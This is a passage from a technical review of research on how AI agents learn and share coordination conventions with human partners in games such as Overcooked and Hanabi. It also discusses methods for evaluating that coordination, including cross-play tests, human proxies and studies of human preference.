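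$$D(s) = \sum_a \Big|\, g^t(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s) \Big|$$

To work with a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, adds a new partner module and trains both. To learn a new task with familiar partners, it freezes the partner modules and retrains the task module.

Shih and colleagues prove that this average is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about how best responses vary across partners in a given state. The proof requires that the best response to each partner is a single action. Otherwise, a 50/50 average could mean that one action is best with half the partners and the other is best with the rest, or that choosing between the two at random is best with every partner.

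The model also assumes that a partner's choice in one state is unrelated to the partner's choices in others, which is often false. In a ring kitchen with four corners, unrelated choices would allow 16 patterns of movement, but sensible partners follow only two. Averaged across partners, the split between directions at each corner is 50/50 in both cases, so the task module can't represent the difference. An agent that modeled the link between choices could predict a partner's moves at the other three corners after seeing one.

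The researchers tested the network on three tasks:

- In a bandit game, two players score by choosing the same good arm out of eight, in each of four contexts.
- In a block game, one player sees a two-by-two target and moves the red block. The other can't see the target and moves the blue one, so the first player's moves must also show where the blue block goes.
- The third task was a small version of Hanabi with one colour and a top score of 5.

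The network with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners in all three. In the first two, it also handled new combinations of task and partner better than a modular network without the penalty. But the partners in that test were programs designed to keep their conventions when the task changed.

A study with 23 pairs of people suggests that the assumption is reasonable. Each pair had five tries at a bandit game with four arms, then switched to a new version. In one context, the same two arms were good in both versions, and the number of pairs that matched on their first try rose from 13 in the original version to 22 in the new one. Four pairs had settled on the less popular arm, and all four kept it. In another context, the good arms changed, and only 11 pairs matched on their first try in the new version.

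### Agreeing on procedures

Grouping actions into larger units also shrinks the problem. A cook who knows how to make a roux needs one instruction instead of several. *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) studied how 49 pairs of people agreed on such units. One person saw two block towers and typed instructions for building them, and the other placed the eight blocks. The builder couldn't reply, but the instructor saw every placement. Three towers recurred over twelve trials.

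Early instructions described single blocks, while later ones increasingly named whole towers, such as a "C shape". Instructions got about 11 words shorter with each repetition, and accuracy rose from an already high level. The vocabularies of different pairs grew more different, as expected of conventions.

The researchers' model combines uncertainty about words with a growing library of routines. Each agent starts with simple commands, such as placing a horizontal block. After each trial it considers adding a routine $f$ to its library $\mathcal{L}$, given the scenes $T_1, \dots, T_N$ it has built:

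$$P(\mathcal{L} \cup \{f\} \mid T_{1..N}) \propto e^{-w\,\text{size}(\mathcal{L} \cup \{f\})} \prod_{n} e^{-\text{MDL}(T_n \mid \mathcal{L} \cup \{f\})}$$

MDL is the length of the shortest program that builds the scene, and $w$ penalises large libraries. With a routine for each tower, a scene takes three commands: build the first tower, move right, and build the second.

The instructor then balances the chance of being understood against the length of the program, which has weight $\beta$. Simulated instructors with $\beta$ above 0.5 switched to short names so early that builders made more mistakes. Those with $\beta = 0$ kept describing single blocks, and those with $\beta = 0.3$ behaved most like people.

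The model assumes that both partners discover the same routines at the same time, so only the names are uncertain. Three names can match three towers in only six ways. A real partner may not yet have grouped the blocks into the same towers. A short name would then fail for the same reason that "the ice skater" fails with a language model that doesn't recognize a skater.

In *PACE* (2024), which is unrelated to the Overcooked agent of the same name, artificial agents do a similar building task. They add routines for a while, then settle on a stable language.

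### Inferring who is doing what

If two cooks already share a list of subtasks, such as chopping the tomato, the agent mainly needs to infer who is doing which. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, did this with a method called Bayesian Delegation. Its hypotheses are assignments of agents to subtasks. Two agents and two subtasks give four assignments, including two in which both agents work on the same subtask. The probability of an assignment $A$ after a history $H$ is

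$$P(A \mid H) \propto P(A) \prod_t \prod_i P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, A_i), \qquad P(a \mid s, A_i) \propto e^{\beta\, Q_{A_i}(s,a)}$$

where $Q_{A_i}(s,a)$ is how useful action $a$ is for agent $i$'s subtask, according to a planner. Here $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent expects others to choose useful actions. The prior $P(A)$ rules out subtasks that can't start yet and favours quick ones.

This largely avoids the problem of delayed feedback, because every step gives evidence about the partner's goal. Suppose the partner stands midway between a tomato on the left and a lettuce on the right. A step to the left puts the partner one step closer to the tomato and one step further from the lettuce. If each step takes one point off the score and $\beta = 1$, the odds that the partner is going for the tomato rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

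The agent acts on the most probable assignment. If both agents have the same subtask, it plans for both and does its own part, such as passing food across a counter. Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of these agents finished in 35 steps on average, compared with 38 for agents that never updated their beliefs, 50 for agents that started with equal probabilities, and 71 for agents that ignored their partners. When the partner was a different kind of agent, the lead over agents that started with equal probabilities shrank to less than one step.

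Forty-five people also watched recorded scenes and rated which subtasks the agents were doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their ratings better than the simpler methods did, but no people played alongside it.

Bayesian Delegation infers intentions but not conventions. It resets to its prior whenever a subtask ends, so it never learns that a particular partner always starts with the tomato. Adding counts of each partner's earlier choices to the prior would fix this.

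### Measuring conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi makes it possible to measure how much an action communicates beyond its literal content, because the rules fix exactly what a hint guarantees. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated the probability $\hat p_i$ that each card a player put down would fail, given the hints so far and the visible cards but ignoring why the partner chose those hints. With $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the convention gap over $N$ plays is

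$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

For example, hints might show that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit this description and three of them are playable, so the predicted chance that playing the card fails, $\hat p$, is 5/8, or 62.5%. If such plays actually fail only 10% of the time, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates is 52.5 percentage points.

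The gap provably approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one. An agent that plays only cards it is sure of has a gap of zero whatever its partner does.

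Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared people with off-belief agents, whose first level takes hints literally and whose higher levels read more into them. The human data are 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on the website hanab.live:

| Player | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
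| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

If people had played the card with the lowest literal risk on each of those turns, they would have failed 15.6% of the time, so they were not just being reckless and getting lucky.

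A larger gap does not mean better play, though. Level 5 averages 24.16 points, while the human games average 18.52.

The gap also depends on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games that people had played with three rule-based agents. People took similar literal risks with all three (38% to 41%). The gap was 24.1 points with an agent that reasons about intentions when giving and receiving hints, and 20.2 points with one that does so only when giving them. It was 6.2 points with an agent that never reasons about intentions, and people's plays with that agent failed 34% of the time. Designers should therefore expect people to read meaning into an agent's hints even when the agent intended none.

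### Hints about a different card

The gap is concentrated in certain states. Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from its rule of playing a card as soon as the partner names the card's colour. These plays should fail 41% of the time, but they fail less than 1% of the time. For both people and agents, the gap is largest in the middle of the game. In the first five turns, it is 18 points for people and 7 for level 5.

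In the situations that people and agents both handle by convention, people are not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. People and agents differ mainly in their use of indirect hints, which point to one card but are about another. For example, two players might agree that a premature hint about a 3 means "your newest card is the missing 2". When people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about a different card, the literal failure probability was 70%, but only 6% of the plays failed, a gap of 64 points. Level 5 rarely makes such plays, and its gap on them is 6 points. A second collection of human games shows the same pattern.

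Adding more levels of reasoning may not close this difference. Fukushima and Puphal tried to describe people as a mixture of the five levels, but the estimated depth reached the highest value they allowed. People exceeded every level in 16 of the 20 situations compared. The researchers suggest that off-belief agents may be unable to express indirect hints because they interpret each action as if a fixed earlier policy had produced it.

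People also learn these hints from others. Players on hanab.live publish and teach a system of conventions, so the results may not hold for casual players. Pairs of near-strangers, who appear together only once in the data and have at most two recorded games each, already had a gap of 22 points, compared with 27 for pairs with five or more games together. So most of what these players expected of each other must have come from the community.

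### Blocking conventions one at a time

To find out which conventions matter, Fukushima and Puphal blocked certain plays by level 5 agents, which took their next-best action instead. Blocking any frequent play disrupts the game, so for comparison, the researchers also blocked plays at random at the same rate.

Blocking all immediate responses to colour hints lowered the score from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents mostly played the same cards a turn later, so they still used the information in the hint. Forbidding them to play any card they knew only by colour lowered the score by 5.8 points.

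The researchers then blocked the eight types of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time lowered scores by a total of 0.77 points, little more than random blocking did. Blocking all eight at once lowered scores by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer substitute one convention for another. A designer who removed conventions one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The agents had no chance to retrain, so the lasting losses might be smaller.

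### What cloned players lose

An agent that trains with clones of human players can learn only the conventions that survive the cloning. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games and measured its gap in different situations:

| Situation | People | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect colour hint | 61 | −6 |
| Indirect rank hint | 41 | −8 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 49 | −32 |

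The clone did learn the common convention of playing the newest card after a colour hint, with a gap of 60 points. The situations it failed to learn are rare in the training games. A clone of level 5, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of its source's pattern, so the method can preserve conventions.

This test is somewhat unfair to the human clone. It scored zero in every game with its own copy, so the researchers paired it with level 5, which seldom responds to indirect hints and probably doesn't give them either. More data would also help, since clones of level 5 became more faithful as their training set grew to 20,000 games. The human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built for Hanabi learned from nearly 150,000 games and then received further training, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. A designer should still check a clone separately in rare situations, because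 it can play well on average without reproducing the original player's behavior in them.

### Do Overcooked kitchens need conventions?

Overcooked has many steps, but coordination in its standard kitchens may depend little on conventions, since much of the trouble agents have with strangers comes from situations they did not encounter in training. Gessler and colleagues varied the starting situations in training, which alone cut the loss from playing with strangers from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, where chefs have to agree on a direction, the loss fell only from 118 points to 71.

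*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 common test scenarios, including both versions of Overcooked and Hanabi. Agents needed memory to score well in only 43% of them. But those agents had trained together, so they had no new partner to learn about. Memory could still help an agent work with a stranger in the same Overcooked kitchen.

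A team can get a high score without cooperating. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), people and leading agents often scored well in Overcooked while hardly relying on each other's actions.

OvercookedV2 makes communication necessary by showing the recipe to only one of the two agents. It has three kinds of new kitchen:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed agent can pay to press a button that shows its partner the recipe.
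- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both agents learn whether each delivery was correct.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither, so the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the informed agent uses.

Wrong deliveries lose points. These are average scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind:

| | Grounded | Test-Time | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents with their copies | 154 | 145 | 172 |
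| Self-play agents with strangers | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| The same, with varied starting situations | −17 | −55 | 112 |
| Other-Play with strangers | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play with strangers | 46 | 6 | 1 |

Varied starting situations help a lot in Demo Cook, but no method does well with strangers in the Test-Time kitchen. That kitchen is the closest to a repeated reference game, because the agent that sees the recipe is the speaker, an object on the counter can serve as a word, and each delivery provides feedback. The Test-Time kitchen would therefore be a natural place to test an agent based on CHAI.

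Progress since then has been narrow. Benintendi and colleagues tested their attention-sharing method only in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen. Other work, such as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, still uses the original game.

### What a designer can take from CHAI

The structure of CHAI's inference carries over well to tasks with many steps, and an agent needs it only for choices on which competent partners differ. If, of ten earlier partners, seven went clockwise and six left plates beside the pot, CHAI's counting rule for two options leads the agent to expect the next partner to go clockwise with probability $8/12 \approx 0.67$ and to leave plates there with probability $7/12 \approx 0.58$. The agent then updates each expectation only in states where that choice arises.

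Partial pooling is a reasonable design for such tasks, and the near-strangers on hanab.live show how much people can draw on their community's conventions. But none of these studies moved people between partners in a kitchen or a card game to test whether they partly reset with each new partner and gradually carry conventions over, as they do with tangrams.

No one has shown that exact inference is practical in these tasks either. Bayesian Delegation can list every hypothesis only because it considers just a few subtasks, and it relies on an approximate planner to judge each action. Shih and colleagues' network doesn't calculate probabilities over partners.

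Agents also haven't matched how quickly people learn. In the study with 23 pairs, at least 22 agreed in every context by the fifth try. CooT, the Overcooked agent that adapts from records of earlier games, needs about 15 full games with a partner to reach its best performance. Coordinating in a kitchen is much harder than choosing among four arms, so a fair comparison would need people and agents to learn the same task with the same partners.

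## Testing whether the agent coordinates with people

Only a trial with people tests coordination with people directly, but such trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run cheaper tests first. The partners, in the order an agent should meet them, are:

| Partner | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own copy | The agent can do the task | Whether it relies on a private code |
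| Same method, different seeds | Separate training runs produce compatible habits | Whether anyone else shares those habits |
| Agents from other methods | The agent copes with habits its own method didn't produce | Whether people have similar habits |
| Held-out partners with chosen habits | The agent copes with those habits | Whether the designer chose the right ones |
| Human proxies | The agent copes with recorded styles of human play | How people react to this particular agent |
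| People | The team works, at least with people like these | Whether the agent or the person did the adapting |

The self-play score is a rough upper limit for the later scores. A designer shouldn't stop after the second test, because Hu and colleagues compared Other-Play with a self-play agent that did well with agents from other seeds but badly with people. Kang and colleagues followed most of these steps with State-Blocked Coordination. Besides scores, they counted players' blocked attempts to move per delivery.

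### Reading a cross-play table

In this invented example, A1 and A2 come from separate training runs of method A, and B1 and B2 from separate runs of method B. Each cell gives the average score of a pair:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 200 | 40 | 110 | 50 |
| **A2** | 40 | 200 | 60 | 100 |
| **B1** | 110 | 60 | 170 | 160 |
| **B2** | 50 | 100 | 160 | 170 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores. Method A averages 200 in self-play but only 40 between seeds, a gap of 160, so its two agents probably learned incompatible habits. Method B's gap is only 10. But pairs with one agent from each method average 80, so B's agents coordinate much better with each other than with A's. They may share a convention that their training always produces.

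A small gap is a good sign only if the scores are high, because two agents that never deliver any soup also have no gap. We also can't tell from a low score whether the two agents' conventions clashed or one of them stopped acting in an unfamiliar situation.

Eight training runs make 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent measurements because each run appears in seven of them. In one case that Wolski and colleagues describe, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents, and 18 of the 28 pairs included at least one of those three. Treating all 28 scores as independent would make the average look more precise than it is, so Wolski and colleagues estimate the uncertainty using each run in only one pair.

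### Choosing held-out partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, built a toolkit that supplies test partners for Overcooked and a football game. It works in four steps:

1. Draw random preferences for up to three events, such as picking up dishes, and add them to the ordinary game reward. Train a partner on this reward, together with a best response to it.
2. Repeat this to get up to 194 candidates, leaving out any that can't complete a delivery even with their best response.
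3. Select a set whose best responses behave as differently as possible. Two partners with different habits may call for the same response, in which case the second adds little to the test.
4. Add earlier, less skilled copies of the selected partners.

The agent's result with partner $k$ is its score as a share of what the best response earned:

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_k)}{J(\mathrm{BR}_k, \pi_k)}$$

If an agent scores 60 with each of two partners, its raw scores are the same, but its normalized score is 0.75 if the best response to the partner scored 80 and 0.5 if it scored 120.

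The toolkit averages the middle half of these ratios. This makes the result more stable, but an agent could fail completely with a fifth of its partners without lowering its average, so a designer should also report the worst ratios. The list of events is handmade, so the test can't cover habits that nobody thought of. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains agents with partners built much like the test's, came first in 48% of the toolkit's Overcooked comparisons. This similarity may have helped.

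Wang and colleagues compared the toolkit's rankings with scores from 145 people, who each played about a minute with each agent in two kitchens. The table gives the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

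This is encouraging, but it is based on five methods and two kitchens, and plain self-play came last in every ranking. The methods barely differed in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, so a good result in either is weak evidence that an agent coordinates well with people.

### A public test with human proxies

In the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues offer a standard test with human proxies for Hanabi. Entrants receive 3,079 human games to learn from. They register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can tune an agent to them. An optional second part asks the agent to predict people's moves in games it hasn't seen. Some of the two-player results from the launch in June 2025 were:

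| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted people's moves best but coordinated worst, probably because its own errors took it into positions it had no examples of. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 over 100 games, or 9.91 when the prompt described the players' conventions. These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

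At launch, the organisers had checked the proxies only against recordings and clones, and nobody had tested them with people. In two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the person's actual move 63% of the time, and they gave hints about as often as people do. The proxies react to their partner within a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next as a person would. Fukushima and Puphal note that the released games were selected by final score. No released two-player game scored below 13, so entrants see few examples of coordination breaking down.

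### When people dislike a partner they score well with

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. Team scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), although a study this small could miss a real difference. But people preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more and which they understood more. One person scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Another complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

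A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), partly confirmed this. In it, 241 people played four games with each of two agents drawn from a pool of eight. With a randomly moving agent excluded, the correlation between team score and people's ratings of the teamwork was only 0.20, which means score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. How well an agent played with agents built by other methods did not predict its rating.

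But SmartBot and Other-Play got similar ratings this time. The change may be because the 2021 participants were mostly experienced players, the group that disliked Other-Play. Off-belief agents were among the highest rated, and off-belief learning also scored highest in the two-player proxy test, so people sometimes do prefer the agents that score well.

In Overcooked, scores and people's preferences mostly agree. People's rankings broadly matched the scores in the ZSC-Eval study, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the highest-scoring agent was also the one people found most adaptable and least frustrating. One possible reason the two agree less in Hanabi is that the score depends heavily on the luck of the deck, whereas any player can see a partner throw away a card that the player has just hinted at. Designers should measure both. For the latter, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues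 (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires, one about how cooperative the partner seemed and one about the sense of being a team.

### The same policy at two speeds

An agent may also fail with people because it acts at the wrong pace. In 2026, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested one self-play policy in Overcooked at two speeds. With 91 people it acted on every frame, and with another 85 it waited between actions for intervals taken from human play. Each person played 20 games. The researchers divided the mixed teams' deliveries by those of the better of two comparison groups, pairs of people and pairs of agents:

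| | Agent at full speed | Agent at human pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams, relative to the better comparison group | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within mixed teams | 1.27 | 1.39 |

Slowing the agent also slowed the pairs of agents that the mixed teams were compared with, so the rise from 0.13 to 0.75 does not mean that mixed teams delivered six times as much. The pairs of agents had been far ahead of pairs of people and were now level with them. If the fast pairs of agents had delivered five times as much as pairs of people, for example, the mixed teams would have risen only from 0.65 to about 0.75 of the human level.

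The change in how teams divided the work is easier to interpret. With the fast agent, people did more of every job. At human pace, the agent did relatively more of the onion work and people did more of the plating, and the workload was more balanced (p < 0.001). The policy was the same in both cases, so a tester who saw only the behaviour might have concluded that the slower agent had better conventions. The policy had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so part of the problem may have been that it was unfamiliar with slower partners.

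Agents being compared should act at the same pace. In their Hanabi study of human-regularised search, Hu and colleagues made both agents pause before each move, and pause longer when the choice was less clear. The pauses offset differences in computing time and helped hide which players were programs.

### A partner-swap test

None of these tests shows whether an agent carries conventions from one person to the next as people do. The tangram experiments in which people changed partners suggest a test that would:

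1. Teach each person one of two equally good conventions, A or B, in practice rounds with a scripted partner.
2. Have a fresh copy of the agent play four rounds with each of four people in turn. Three of them learned A and the last learned B. In half of the sequences, reverse A and B.
3. Tell the agent when its partner changes, but leave its memory intact.
4. Record both players' choices in every round, then repeat the sequence with new people and another fresh copy.

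Suppose people stick to what they learned, and the agent expects them to do so 90% of the time. If the agent always picks the option it thinks more likely, CHAI's counting rule predicts this many matches out of four:

| | First person (A) | Second (A) | Third (A) | Fourth (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools everything | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Pools nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 |
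| Pools partly | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14.5 |

The partial-pooling agent starts with A when it meets the fourth person, fails once and switches to B. The agent that pools everything never switches, because four rounds of B can't outweigh twelve rounds of A. Total scores are nearly the same for partial pooling and no pooling, so the tester has to look at the first round with each new person to tell them apart.

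In a reference game, the tester would count the words in each description and look for the human pattern, in which descriptions get longer each time the partner changes but start a little shorter than they did with the previous partner.

Current studies can't detect these patterns. People in the study by Zhang and colleagues played a single 200-step game with each agent, and those in the ZSC-Eval study played a single 400-step game per kitchen. In the CooT and NestRL studies, people played several consecutive games with the same agent, which is enough to see improvement with one person. But those agents start afresh with each new person, so there was no carry-over from one person to the next to measure.

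### Who learned?

Real people may give in and adopt the agent's convention. An agent that pools its experience with all partners would then match the fourth person in most rounds without learning anything about them. Recording who switched helps, but the surest check is to randomly assign people to three versions of the agent and run the same test with each. One version keeps its memory throughout, one loses it at every change of partner, and one loses it after every round. If scores rise with the version that forgets after every round, the people are learning. Any further improvement with the version that forgets only between partners comes from the agent learning about the person. A better first round with the version that never forgets comes from what the agent learned with earlier partners.

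Detecting carry-over takes many people, because each person has only one first round and extra rounds with the same person don't help. Suppose the agent matches new people in the first round 70% of the time with carry-over and 50% without. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the tester needs about 90 first rounds for each version. Only the second and third people in each sequence provide these, so each version needs 45 sequences, or 180 people. A graded measure such as description length should need fewer people.

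When each person plays with several agents, practice can distort the comparison. In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, scores rose from the first set of games to the second (p = 0.009), although neither agent was learning. Randomising the order spreads this benefit evenly across the agents, but people may still carry habits from one agent to the next. The tester should therefore also compare the agents using only the games each person played with their first agent.

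People's skill varies too. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study in which 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent. Its analysis will use a model of this form:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score with agent $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the agent, $u_i$ is how far this person is above or below average, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is chance variation. The model compares each person with themselves, but it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that skill adds the same amount with every agent. In the Hanabi study by Hu and colleagues, non-experts tended to do better with the AI agents than with human experts, while experts did better with other experts. A tester should therefore estimate each agent's effect separately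 for beginners and experts, which again takes more people.
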